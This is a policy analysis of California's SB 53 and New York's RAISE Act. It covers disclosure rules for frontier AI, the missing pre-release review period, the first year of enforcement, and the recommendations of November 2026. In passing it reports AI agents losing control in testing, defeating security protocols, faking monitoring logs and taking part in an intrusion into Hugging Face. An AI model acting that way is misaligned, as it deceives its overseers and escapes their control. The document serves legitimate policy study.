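Americans for Responsible Innovation has criticized SB 53 for providing no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises. Audits could address this, since an auditor with access to internal records might discover that a company had skipped a promised test even if no employee reported it. But if the auditor only checks whether a company followed its own framework, a developer that promises little can pass easily.

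An audit in Illinois could also affect a developer's legal position in California and New York, because most developers will probably use one framework everywhere. If an auditor told a company that it had broken its framework and the company kept claiming full compliance, it would struggle to defend that claim in either state as reasonable and made in good faith.

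## Why neither law has a review period

The official papers on SB 53 record no proposal for a review period, and neither the June 2025 New York bill nor the text that replaced it contained one. California settled on disclosure after a stricter bill failed in 2024, an expert group reported on what to do next, and legislators cut back the new bill over the summer of 2025. During that process, people explained why they wanted disclosure, but nobody offered those reasons as grounds for refusing officials time to object.

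### What SB 1047 would have required

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which Senator Wiener also wrote and the Legislature passed in 2024. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 2025 hearing, summarises the earlier bill. SB 1047 covered models trained with 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to protect it against theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm and make reasonable efforts to put safeguards in place. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

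SB 1047 would also have created a Board of Frontier Models inside the Government Operations Agency. According to the committee's summary, the board would have issued guidance, updated the rules on which models were covered and set standards for auditors. The summary lists no power to approve or hold back a release. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that developers would have had to submit their safety plans to the Attorney General, but neither the article nor the summary describes a duty to wait for an answer.

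Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction, so a judge might have stopped a dangerous release. The same was true of the similar ban in the June 2025 New York bill. SB 1047 carried much higher penalties than SB 53. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, its developer could have owed up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30 percent for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $139 million of computing, the maximums would be $13.9 million and $41.7 million.

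The bill would have required developers to hire independent auditors to check their compliance. According to the committee's summary, the auditors would have had no power over releases either.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, a year to the day before he signed SB 53. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly to which models the bill covered. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a model was used, so a large system would face strict standards even for the most basic tasks.

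Newsom wanted any law to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", apparently meaning evidence of how AI systems' abilities are developing. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that companies had to adopt safety protocols and that bad actors had to face severe and enforceable consequences.

He did not mention the ban on unreasonably risky releases, official approval or a waiting period, so the message doesn't show whether he would have accepted a review period.

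Newsom's veto message on SB 1047 is a poor guide to SB 53, which he signed a year later. Like the vetoed bill, SB 53 identifies frontier models by the computing used to train them, regardless of whether they are used in high-risk settings such as hospitals. The Department of Technology's yearly review of the definitions partly provides the adaptability Newsom asked for, but the law still doesn't cover the small, specialised models he worried about.

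### "Trust but verify"

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he asked three academics and policy experts to help the state find another approach. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their working group circulated a draft in March 2025 and published the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June. The report took no position on any bill. It set out eight principles based on "trust but verify", under which the state draws on what companies know about their models but has ways to check what they claim.

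The eight principles favour published safety information, whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation and a system for reporting harm after release. None calls for an official to approve a model or for a fixed wait before release.

Disclosure alone satisfies only half of the idea. If a company publishes "our tests found no serious risk," readers have to trust it until somebody else repeats the tests or inspects the records. In passages that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted, the working group called transparency insufficient without a wider system around it, because developers can disclose only what they know. The group wanted third parties to evaluate models because thousands are willing to do so, their backgrounds are more varied than those of companies' own staff, and they can work without commercial ties to the developer.

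SB 53, however, does not require a developer to use any third-party evaluators.

Bommasani and colleagues also warned that early choices in governing a technology tend to last, and gave the internet as an example. This complicates any plan to start with disclosure and add checks later, because a compulsory wait becomes harder to introduce once companies have organised their launches around publishing a report the same day.

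### The audits that SB 53 lost

The Senate passed an early version of SB 53 by 37 votes to none in May 2025. At the Assembly committee's hearing on 16 July, Wiener agreed to add yearly independent audits, starting in 2030. An auditor would have had to determine whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol over the past year, and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to judge compliance.

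The developer would have had to give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary to answer. The auditor would have sent the Attorney General a high-level summary within 30 days of finishing, and the Attorney General would have included information from the summaries in a yearly report.

The committee argued that a teacher who let students grade their own exams could not expect complete honesty. It chose 2030 because commenters on the working group's draft had said that there were few qualified evaluators and no settled standards for their work. The committee hoped four years would give a market time to develop. It also cited an audit requirement in New York's RAISE Act as support, but linked to an early print of the bill, not the version that passed.

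Even if the audits had survived, they would not have created a review period. They would have covered a year of past conduct, and neither the auditor nor the Attorney General could have used them to delay a release.

Another July amendment would have come closer to creating a review period. It counted a model first reaching a danger threshold in the developer's own protocol as a fifth kind of critical safety incident, which the developer would have had to report to the Attorney General within 15 days. If a company had discovered during testing, 40 days before a planned release, that its model had crossed its threshold for biological weapons, the report would have been due 25 days before the release. The Attorney General would have known about the model before its release but could not have blocked it under the bill.

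By 5 September, legislators had removed both provisions. The committee's next analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the removal of the audits among changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. It does not identify who objected to the audits or why. Legislators also dropped a requirement that companies explain why they decided to release a model and describe the limits of their tests.

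The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September by 45 votes to 7. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), prepared for senators the same day, described the bill as requiring developers to publish their protocols and reports "rather than dictating safety standards". It also described the transparency report as due "before" deployment, although the bill let a company publish it on release. Senators who read only this summary might have expected the public to get some notice before deployment.

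### No proposal to vote on

The committee's July and September lists of changes to SB 53 do not include a review period. Someone may have suggested one in a private negotiation, but the record does not show any legislator proposing one or voting one down. If legislators did consider one, their reasons for leaving it out are unknown.

New York's legislature passed its first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, independently of SB 53's final text and five days before the California working group published its final report. That version already relied on the courts to enforce its ban on unreasonably risky deployment and gave officials no set time to examine a model before deployment.

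New York's rewrite then adopted California's rule that a company may publish its transparency report when it deploys a model. New York's negotiators were willing to depart from California's text, since they added provisions it lacked, including registration and an office that can write regulations, but they did not add a review period. The passages that law firms have quoted from Governor Hochul's approval memorandum do not discuss a wait before release. New York's legislative findings do little to explain the choice, because so much of their wording comes from California.

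### Who gave which reasons

There are five reasons for disclosure, given by different people. Some have much better support in the official record than others.

| Reason | Findings, official analyses and governors' statements | Letters and public statements in 2025 | Later commentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials lack the evidence to set a release standard | Newsom's veto message; the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection on the "evidence dilemma" | | |
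| Expertise sits with the companies | Draft findings of July 2025 | | Ziosi and colleagues |
| Publication creates evidence for later rules | Draft findings, in general terms | Secure AI Project; the head of the AI company Elicit | Ziosi and colleagues |
| Delay has costs | General warnings about holding back innovation | Chamber of Progress, against SB 53 itself | |
| A stricter bill would have been vetoed | Cuts made to meet opposition, but no prediction of a veto | Anthropic on the lessons of SB 1047 | |

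Much of the material for the first three reasons comes from the working group, which Newsom commissioned but whose views were its own. The last reason is mostly an inference from events. None of these people or documents used any of the five reasons to argue against a review period, so the following pages go beyond what was said at the time by applying them to one.

### Officials lack the evidence to set a standard

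An authority that can block a model has to decide how much danger to allow. Newsom insisted that California's rules rest on evidence and science. Bommasani and colleagues found that the science of evaluating AI was still immature, and recommended that policymakers look at marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines.

Suppose a developer finds that novices using its model complete 40 percent of the steps needed to make a pathogen, compared with 25 percent for novices using a search engine. The model clearly helped, but officials have no agreed rule for deciding whether a 15-percentage-point difference should stop a release. The answer may depend on which steps the novices completed.

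The same people warned against waiting for better evidence, which weakens this argument. The International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may prove useless, but waiting may leave society unprepared or make it too late to act. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted that passage at the start of its analysis. The working group counted simulations and adversarial tests as evidence and did not think policymakers had to wait for observed harm.

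A defender of SB 53 can answer that the law already acts on uncertain evidence. To block a model, the state must decide how much risk is acceptable, which it need not do to make a company explain its safeguards. Mistakes in a disclosure rule also do less harm, since they create some needless paperwork, while a mistaken release standard may keep a useful medical tool off the market.

This answer is a good argument against a review where officials judge how dangerous a model is, but a much weaker one against a review where they check whether the company ran the tests its framework promised. To check that, officials need the framework, the test records and someone able to read them, but not a theory of acceptable risk.

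### Expertise sits with the companies

The July draft's findings cited the need to "leverage industry expertise" and the knowledge gap created when companies study their own technology in private. The working group similarly thought that the leading laboratories knew the most about their models' abilities and risks.

The state was not planning to hire many people who could match them. An earlier version of SB 53 would have sent the incident reports to California's Department of Justice, which estimated that it would need eight staff at a cost of about $2 million a year, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. The staff would have been attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, with some help from outside consultants. Such a team could manage a filing system and bring a lawsuit, but it would struggle to assess a model's knowledge of virology in 30 days.

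A company that knows the most about a danger may also have the most reason to hide it. The working group's example was the tobacco industry, which concealed its evidence that smoking caused cancer. On this view, someone else needs to look at the companies' work because the companies have the most expertise.

Supporters of disclosure reply that with publication, one of several thousand outside researchers could catch a flaw in a safety test that a small state office might miss. This advantage mostly comes after release, because until then outsiders can test a model only if the company gives them access.

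The lack of expertise also looks temporary. The working group suggested that states could draw on the technical staff of federal AI institutions, and the legislators who added the audit clause dealt with a shortage of auditors by giving the clause a late start date. They could have done the same for a shortage of reviewers.

### Publication creates the evidence that later rules need

Bommasani and colleagues recommended "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules designed partly to produce the information that later rules will need. Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, made the same case in a letter to legislators, saying the bill would both address severe risks and gather evidence about them. Andreas Stuhlmüller, chief executive of Elicit, went further, saying in Senator Scott Wiener's September 2025 press release *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that SB 53 would help provide "all the evidence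 we need" for informed policy decisions.

Company reports may not show legislators which model is more dangerous or where to set a limit, because each company chooses its own tests and the results may not be comparable. One developer might ask its model 200 written questions about pathogens, while another watches novices attempt a laboratory task with the model's help. A legislator who reads both reports learns only that each company considers its model safe. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that existing model cards vary so much in detail that they can make some models seem safer than they are. The September amendments also removed some of the material that would have been most useful to a future regulator, such as the company's reasons for going ahead with a release.

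Uneven reports are still better than none, because researchers can see which tests companies use and identify weaker ones by comparing reports. Without a legal duty to publish, companies might also disclose less over time. Anthropic warned in its letter supporting SB 53 that laboratories could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete.

So disclosure probably does help later rulemakers, though less than its supporters claimed, and a review period would not prevent this. A company could send its report to a reviewing office 30 days before release and publish it on release day. The public would get the same report, and reviewers' questions might even improve it. The benefit would be lost only if review replaced publication. Wiener's office contrasted SB 53 with the European Union's AI Act on this point, saying that the EU law has companies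 disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency.

### Delay has costs

A review period would delay access to useful models. If a model can find security flaws, for example, banks and hospitals would have to wait longer to use it to fix theirs. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that just writing the safety documents SB 53 requires would take resources away from the timely release of beneficial AI. But neither the group nor the official analyses estimated the losses from a compulsory wait.

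How much a review period would delay a launch depends largely on when the company finishes its report. A 30-day review would cause no delay if the report were ready 40 days before the planned launch, but would add 20 days if it were ready only 10 days before. A company that finished 10 days before each of six releases a year would wait up to 120 extra days in total, although some of the waits might overlap.

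Companies could reduce these delays by finishing their safety work earlier, which might be good in itself because a late test leaves little time to fix whatever it reveals. The delay would also be predictable, unlike under an approval system, because a developer would know from the start when the authority's review period would end.

Even so, a fixed wait would delay every covered release, and most of them may present no serious danger. Legislators could have required a review only when a model first crossed one of its developer's danger thresholds, the event that the July draft would have made reportable. But developers write their own thresholds, so a company that wanted to avoid the review could set them higher.

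### A stricter bill would have been vetoed

It is easy to believe that Newsom would have vetoed a bill with a review period, though no one in these documents says so outright. He had rejected SB 1047, and by September 2025 its successor had lost even an audit requirement that would not have started for more than four years. In New York, Hochul refused to accept the June bill as written, even though it had no review period.

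SB 53's supporters also presented it as a modest step. Anthropic contrasted the bill's disclosure requirements with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates", and Wiener's office said the bill put into law commitments that the companies had already made. A review period would have required something the companies had not promised.

Newsom's stated objections, however, don't show that a review period was what he could not accept. They are also weak evidence of what he would have refused, because he criticised SB 1047 for selecting models by size and then signed a law in 2025 that does the same. Nobody tried a short bill with a 30-day wait and no board, release ban or percentage penalties, which would have been very different from SB 1047.

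Wiener could reasonably answer that he had already lost a year to one veto and had little reason to risk another. That persuasively explains why SB 53 is so light, but it doesn't show that the public is better off without a review period. What a governor will accept can also change, and by late 2026 Newsom was backing emergency shutdown orders.

### An alarming report on release day

The argument about evidence is the most important one, and a hard case shows how much it can justify. Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a large developer releases a model and publishes an honest transparency report at the same moment. The model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. A filter blocks such requests, but testers got past it in 3 of every 100 attempts. The company's framework permits release if the filter stops at least 95 percent of attempts, so the release complies.

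The company has complied with SB 53, so California's Attorney General has no violation to sue over that day. The company has had no critical safety incident to report, and neither Cal OES nor DIGIT can stop the release.

Officials could still warn the public or ask the company to pause. Either state's attorney general could look for another law under which to seek an emergency court order, but customers would be using the model in the meantime. The attorney general would also have to persuade the judge that an openly disclosed risk was unlawful, without misleading statements like those on which California's case against OpenAI partly relies.

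The effect of a 30-day review would have depended on the grounds on which reviewers could object. The table compares this model with one whose developer skipped a test required by its own framework and hid the omission. The first row describes advance notice without a power to object, which is less than a true review period.

| Reviewers' power | The nerve-agent model | The model with the skipped test |
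|---|---|---|
| None; they only receive the report early | The company releases it, after officials have had 30 days to prepare | The company releases it, even if officials discover the omission |
| To object if the developer has broken its framework | The company releases it, because it has broken nothing | Officials can stop it if they discover the omission |
| To object if the risk is unreasonable | Officials can stop it, but must defend their judgement if the company sues | Officials can stop it if they can show that the risk is unreasonable |

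Without a standard, reviewers could not properly have blocked the nerve-agent model. If the law let them object without specifying the grounds, they might approve everything to avoid a lawsuit, or block whatever alarmed them and lose in court. This is the strongest argument for California's design.

Officials would still have gained a month, in which they could have asked chemists to repeat the tests, pressed the company to improve its filter, or alerted hospitals and the suppliers of certain chemicals. That month would matter most if the company planned to publish the model's weights, since it could not take them back afterwards.

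A review period could also do harm if the state didn't use it. If an overworked office let the 30 days pass without reading a company's plans, the company could truthfully tell customers that the plans had gone through the state's review period without objection. Newsom's warning about a false sense of security, which concerned the choice of models to regulate, would apply at least as well here.

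The July draft's two questions for auditors offered a limited standard in 2025. A reviewer who asked them before a release could object to the skipped test, or to a promise too vague to check. But the reviewer would have to allow the release after reading the honest report on nerve agents, because no legislature has yet decided how often a filter may fail.

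## What the first year shows and what officials propose to add

At the start of December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months and New York's law had yet to take effect, so almost all the evidence on how such laws work comes from California. In February, when SB 53 was a month old, Senator Wiener said it was too soon to judge his act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). A partial judgement is possible now, but there will be no official figures until 2027, when the first yearly reports from Cal OES and the Attorney General are due.

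When Newsom signed the act, the Office of the Governor of California (2025) said it would give companies and the public a way to report potential critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and hold companies accountable through civil penalties. Ziosi and colleagues describe a broader aim of producing evidence about AI risks that later policy can use. The act could meet these aims only if companies published what it requires, the state learned things it would otherwise have missed, and at least some developers changed their behavior.

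### What companies published

Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the best-known developers, issued safety documents with their major releases during the year. Anthropic also posted its compliance framework almost two weeks before the act took effect.

Nobody knows what share of covered companies complied, because California keeps no list of them. If a little-known company trained a frontier model and published nothing, outsiders might never notice. New York's register will help from 2027, but only for large developers.

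It is also hard to say how much of this publishing SB 53 caused, since the leading companies were already issuing system cards and safety policies. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is the clearest example of a document that exists because of the act. For system cards, the act has so far mainly made it unlawful for a company to stop producing them.

### What the state learned

California has not published a count of incident reports, internal-use summaries or employees' tips. When a legislator asked at an August hearing whether the reporting portal had received anything, the Cal OES official there did not answer directly. The yearly reports should include totals for incidents and employees' tips, but SB 53 does not require a public count of internal-use summaries. If five large developers had each filed one summary per quarter for the first three quarters of 2026, Cal OES would hold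 15 documents, and the public would not know whether they were detailed or nearly empty.

The most important discoveries of the year seem to have reached the state by routes other than SB 53 incident reports. The companies made the Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's three cases public, and Cal OES concluded that the act had not required a report on the intrusion. Attorney General Bonta says OpenAI told his office about more than 80 losses of control during testing, but he does not appear to have said that any of them was filed as an incident report under SB 53.

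Newsom's reasons for strengthening the law support the same conclusion. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, he cited "revelations" about people apparently trying to use AI products to create bioweapons and about AI agents working to defeat security protocols. The word "revelations" suggests that he was relying more on public disclosures than on confidential filings, though he could hardly have quoted the filings if he had them.

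That last point limits any criticism of the reporting system. Cal OES said in August that it was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents, and it may have learned a lot from those conversations. Because the system is confidential, it could be working without outsiders seeing the results. But SB 53 was also supposed to inform later policy, and legislators considering new bills this winter will draw mostly on lawsuits, newspaper reports and what companies chose to reveal.

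### Whether any developer behaved differently

No developer appears to have said publicly that it delayed a release or added a safeguard because its framework required it and had become enforceable. Such a decision would be the clearest sign that the laws have had an effect.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex came closest to a test, but OpenAI stood by its release and no public penalty followed. Zhu's small comparison of policy revisions found no improvement after the act took effect.

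Deterrence can be hard to see. If a company's lawyer removed an exaggerated claim from a draft system card because of the false-statement rule, the act would have worked without anyone outside the company knowing. Visible improvements would also be difficult to attribute to the act. Companies that sell in Europe also face the European Union's rules, and a developer that tightened its testing in the autumn of 2026 could have been reacting to the Hugging Face intrusion or the threat of a lawsuit.

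ARI quotes Newsom as saying that the act "does a little, not enough". The public evidence roughly supports that view. The act wrote existing disclosure practices into law and created offices and channels that later laws can use, but there is little sign that it changed how companies build or release models.

### An assessment by people close to the law

The fullest study of how to put the act into practice, written by Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment in November 2026, is more favourable. They call SB 53 "a critical first step" and treat it as an experiment from which other governments can learn, but say that more should follow. They think California still has to build up its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research.

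According to the paper, other governments will probably go further than California has, and many will want confidence that a model has undergone appropriate safety testing before they allow its deployment. That would be close to an approval regime, and the testing methods and evaluators that California develops could serve such a regime as easily as they serve a disclosure law.

ARI, writing a year before Ziosi and colleagues and before the act took effect, also considered SB 53 a first step towards transparency, but thought the lack of verification made it unfit to be the federal standard. Ziosi and colleagues think that experience with the act can support federal policy. The two positions are compatible if Congress learns from the act without copying it. Evidence from the first year supports ARI's concern about verification, since no official is publicly known to have checked a company's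 compliance with its framework before somebody complained.

Several contributors to the Carnegie study helped design the approach it assesses, or have since joined the organisations involved. Scott Singer, the lead writer, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar both worked on the 2025 report that proposed "trust but verify". Cuéllar is now chief global affairs officer at Anthropic. Michael Chen, another of the writers, now works at Cal OES, and Dean Ball, a member of the study's advisory group, is at OpenAI. The study discloses these moves and states that the work on it preceded them.

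None of this makes the study's conclusions wrong, and Chen's move gives Cal OES expertise it needs. But it does show how small the field is. The people qualified to judge a frontier developer's safety work are often people such a developer might hire, which is awkward for every proposal that depends on independent evaluators.

### The proposals and their legal status

Newsom's September order gave the Government Operations Agency and Cal OES until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), he asked how the state could require outside safety evaluators at AI companies, independent verification of the frameworks that SB 53 requires, and a "kill switch". He also asked how to widen incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

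Newsom released the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in Washington on 18 November and urged Congress and President Trump to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum standard, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The report's recommendations have no legal force unless the Legislature enacts them. Legislators can propose new bills only when they return on 7 December, according to CalMatters.

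| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | When the check would operate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent verification organisations (SB 813) | California law | At any stage, where someone engages one |
| Registry and conduct standards for AI auditors (AB 1405) | California law | Indirectly, by making audits more reliable |
| Extending SB 53 to models in training or evaluation | Request from OpenAI | Before release |
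| State safety standards with compulsory independent testing | Recommendation | Before release and during use |
| Wider incident reports within 48 hours | Recommendation | After an incident, sometimes before anyone is hurt |
| Emergency shutdown orders | Recommendation in California; the governor is considering them in New York | Mainly during use |
| Limits on using AI to build AI | Recommendation | Before release |
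| Protection for contractors and former employees | Recommendation | At any stage |
| Research centre at Binghamton University | New York initiative, outside the RAISE Act | Mainly after release |

### Independent verifiers

California has already responded to the complaint that nobody checks companies' claims, but it has not yet made the checks compulsory. Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies with the expertise to assess AI models for safety risks. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Bauer-Kahan said the state could not expect industry "to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits,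 assessments*.

The Governor of California's office says the SB 813 organisations "can" assess models, whereas that headline suggests that developers must now submit to audits. Compulsory testing is one of the November recommendations. The two laws mostly help create a supply of qualified assessors, and later legislation might create demand for them.

The standards that assessors apply matter as much as whether an assessment takes place. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an earlier version of SB 813 that had two levels of assessment. Ordinary auditors would have checked whether a system met minimum standards based on California's legal requirements, while independent verification organisations would have judged whether it substantially exceeded those standards and reflected emerging best practice.

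The two levels could produce very different results for a frontier developer. Suppose a company's framework says only that it "may consider" outside testing for biological risks, and the company does none. An auditor checking compliance with SB 53 would find nothing wrong, because the company followed its framework, but an assessor applying best practice would mark the company down.

The other difficulty is auditors' independence. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors want to keep working with the laboratories and so are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with them. An evaluator that depends on a company's permission has a reason to soften bad news even if the company never asks it to.

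To address this, the November recommendations propose that the state license verification organisations, with the power to revoke the licence of any that loses its independence or lacks technical skill. The state would also consider assigning evaluators to companies. This would do more than licensing, because if a company cannot choose its evaluator, the evaluator would not lose its next contract by writing a harsh report. Assignment would not help with an evaluator's employee who hopes the company will hire them later, and the state would need enough qualified organisations to choose from.

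The audits that legislators briefly added to SB 53 would not have started until 2030, but Newsom has now ordered agencies to speed up both new laws. The incidents of 2026 strengthened the case for checks but did not increase the number of evaluators, and a hurried system could license organisations that are not ready. The panel also suggested funding CalCompute through a surcharge on the fees companies pay auditors. As long as audits remain voluntary, the surcharge would discourage companies from buying them.

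### Standards set by the state

Under SB 53, the developer decides how much danger is acceptable. The November recommendations would give part of that decision to the state. It would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, drawing on national and international standards. According to UA.News, the licensed verifiers would turn the state's standards into test procedures, have sufficient access to the models and give regulators unredacted findings.

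This would be the largest change to the current design. In a September executive order, Newsom credited SB 53 with having "established baseline requirements" for deploying safe AI. Two months later, his administration recommended that the state, "not companies themselves", set the baseline.

Accounts differ on who would have to meet the standards. The governor's announcement refers to all AI developers, while UA.News refers to major developers of advanced models. Whether a well-funded start-up with little revenue remains exempt depends on which description a bill follows.

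The recommendations, as the governor's office and the press describe them, do not include an actual standard. The first standards might cover procedure, such as which dangers a developer must test for and how many attempts testers must make. Such rules would be easier to defend in court than a numerical limit on risk, and they would make companies' results easier to compare.

### Whether any of this amounts to a review before release

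The governor's office says companies should undergo independent testing and verification through "all stages of model training, development, and deployment", so some testing would take place before release. But neither the governor's announcement nor the accounts by CalMatters and UA.News describe a fixed waiting period or a requirement that an official approve a model before its release.

The consequences of a failed test would determine how closely the scheme resembled a review period. Suppose a developer plans a release for 1 March, and in January a verifier finds that the model's nerve-agent filter fails in 3 of every 100 attempts. If a state standard allowed only one failure in 100 and the law barred the release of models that didn't meet the standards, the company would have to repair the filter first. The finding would then work much like a refusal of approval, though it would come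 from a licensed private organisation. If the law only penalised the breach, the company could release the model and pay the penalty. If there were no numerical standard, officials would have the finding weeks before the release but no clear basis for acting on it.

A proposed ballot measure went further. In February 2026, *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), the California Attorney General's official title and summary for the initiative, described a seven-member California AI Safety Commission. Certain large companies would have to submit a safety plan and notify the commission before expanding their systems' capabilities. The commission could delay an expansion in limited circumstances and within set time limits, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, and would issue, modify or revoke annual certifications based on companies' plans.

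That combines a review period with something like a licence. The advance notice would give officials time to object, and the limits on their power to delay would keep the process from becoming an approval requirement for every model. The trigger would also raise problems, because a company can expand a system's capabilities by giving it new tools as well as by training it, and a broad definition could require notice of routine updates. The measure had not become law when Newsom released the November recommendations.

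### Incidents and models still in testing

The proposals on incident reporting respond most directly to the events of 2026. California's deadline would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, compared with 72 hours in New York. In the earlier example of the chemical leak, California officials would hear about it a day before New York officials instead of up to 12 days after.

The wider definition would matter more than the shorter deadline. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, so the state would have learned nothing new from a report due within 48 hours of that day. A duty to report losses of control that hurt nobody might have required OpenAI to report the earlier events, such as the irregular activity it noticed in May. CalMatters reported in September that advocates of stricter regulation have asked for a lower threshold for that reason.

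A lower threshold would also create more work. If five developers each counted as many losses of control in testing as OpenAI, which reported more than 80, they would file over 400 reports. Cal OES would need staff who could tell harmless anomalies from warning signs. Ziosi and colleagues say California has to decide early how to triage incident information.

In August, after the intrusion, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, so that monitoring would begin before a company releases a model to customers. OpenAI had opposed the act in 2025. It may have concluded that the danger now arises at an earlier stage, and it may also prefer a rule that binds its competitors to one it adopts alone. The act does have a gap here, because nothing in it requires a secure test environment.

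If developers did the monitoring, the state would still have to rely on their accounts and on logs that agents can fake, as some did in July. A duty to monitor would therefore be more useful if developers also had to let an outside verifier examine the records.

### Emergency shutdown orders

The November recommendations would limit shutdown orders to cases with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed, and Cal OES would have to investigate afterwards. CalMatters describes the power as a backstop for cases in which a company refuses to contain a system itself.

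The recommendations also revive SB 1047's requirement that companies be able to shut a model down, and add a requirement to demonstrate that the shutdown works. The demonstration may be the more useful part, because a company that has never tested how to stop thousands of agents running in several data centres may be unable to carry out a shutdown order.

The main weakness of a shutdown power is speed. If California had already held this power in July, officials would not have known whom to order until OpenAI identified its models, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Officials could then have halted further tests, and doing so might have been valuable, but they could not have stopped the intrusion. A shutdown power therefore depends on earlier information from monitoring or incident reports, and would do little if the Legislature passed it alone. It also would not work on a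 model whose weights anyone can download.

The high standard of proof also limits this power. The model with the leaky nerve-agent filter is a serious risk, but officials might struggle to show that a catastrophe was imminent on the day of release. The power is designed for emergencies, and most decisions about whether a model is safe enough to sell are not emergencies. A lower standard would let officials act sooner, but it would also lead to more mistaken orders against products that hospitals and businesses rely on.

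New York has no comparable proposal in detail, only Governor Hochul's stated interest.

### Limits on using AI to build AI

The most novel recommendation concerns recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office defines as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. The state could cap the development and use of such systems, and developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

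A computing figure would be comparable between companies and over time, unlike the internal-use summaries, whose contents neither law specifies. If a developer reported that the share of its research computing run by AI agents had risen from 5 percent to 40 percent in two quarters, officials would have reason to ask questions before any model reached the public.

A cap would be much harder to write. If it covered only work done without human input, a company could avoid it by having one employee approve each step, even if the employee understood little of what the system was doing. A cap on computing would avoid that problem but would need a rule for ordinary work, since a programmer who uses an AI assistant to fix a training script is also using AI to build AI. Disclosure would give legislators some basis for drawing that line, which is a good argument for requiring it first. The argument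 against waiting is that the practice may advance faster than the Legislature can regulate it.

### Objections

Industry's position is less uniform than it was over SB 1047. Anthropic's Cuéllar welcomed the November report for advancing the conversation on issues like independent evaluation. The remarks CalMatters published do not address shutdown orders or the cap. Trade associations, including TechCA, opposed AB 1405 while it was before the Legislature, according to a California Senate committee's analysis. Many smaller firms and their investors would prefer no new rules. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) found founders and venture capitalists in San Francisco delighted with the White House's hands-off approach.

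Their concern has some merit where the recommendations are vague. A start-up cannot plan for standards that do not exist yet. If the standards applied to every AI developer, as the governor's announcement suggests, the cost of a licensed verifier would burden a company with 20 employees far more than OpenAI. Limiting the rules to large frontier developers would address most of this concern.

The recommendations cover only catastrophic risk, so people who want stricter rules can object that they leave out discrimination, job losses and harm to children's mental health. According to CalMatters, the panel responds that a system of accredited auditors built for catastrophic risk will make it easier to test models for other harms later. The recommendations CalMatters lists also don't include raising SB 53's $1 million maximum penalty, so a company could still find it cheaper to break a state standard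 than to meet it.

The proposed changes to whistleblower protection leave a similar gap. Extending protection to contractors and former employees would cover outside testers and people who resign over safety, as a researcher at Anthropic did in September. But the act would apparently still not protect an engineer outside the safety teams who came across a dangerous but lawful plan.

### California and New York may diverge again

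New York rewrote its law so that companies could follow one set of rules in both states. If California adopts even half of the November recommendations, the two laws will differ on what counts as an incident, how quickly to report it and who tests a model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, warns that seemingly minor disagreements over definitions and scope can become serious obstacles to legislation.

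DIGIT could close part of the gap by requiring more reports, but it almost certainly could not use regulation to create a shutdown power or make testing compulsory. The research centre at Binghamton University gives New York some independent expertise, though a developer can deny it access to an unreleased model.

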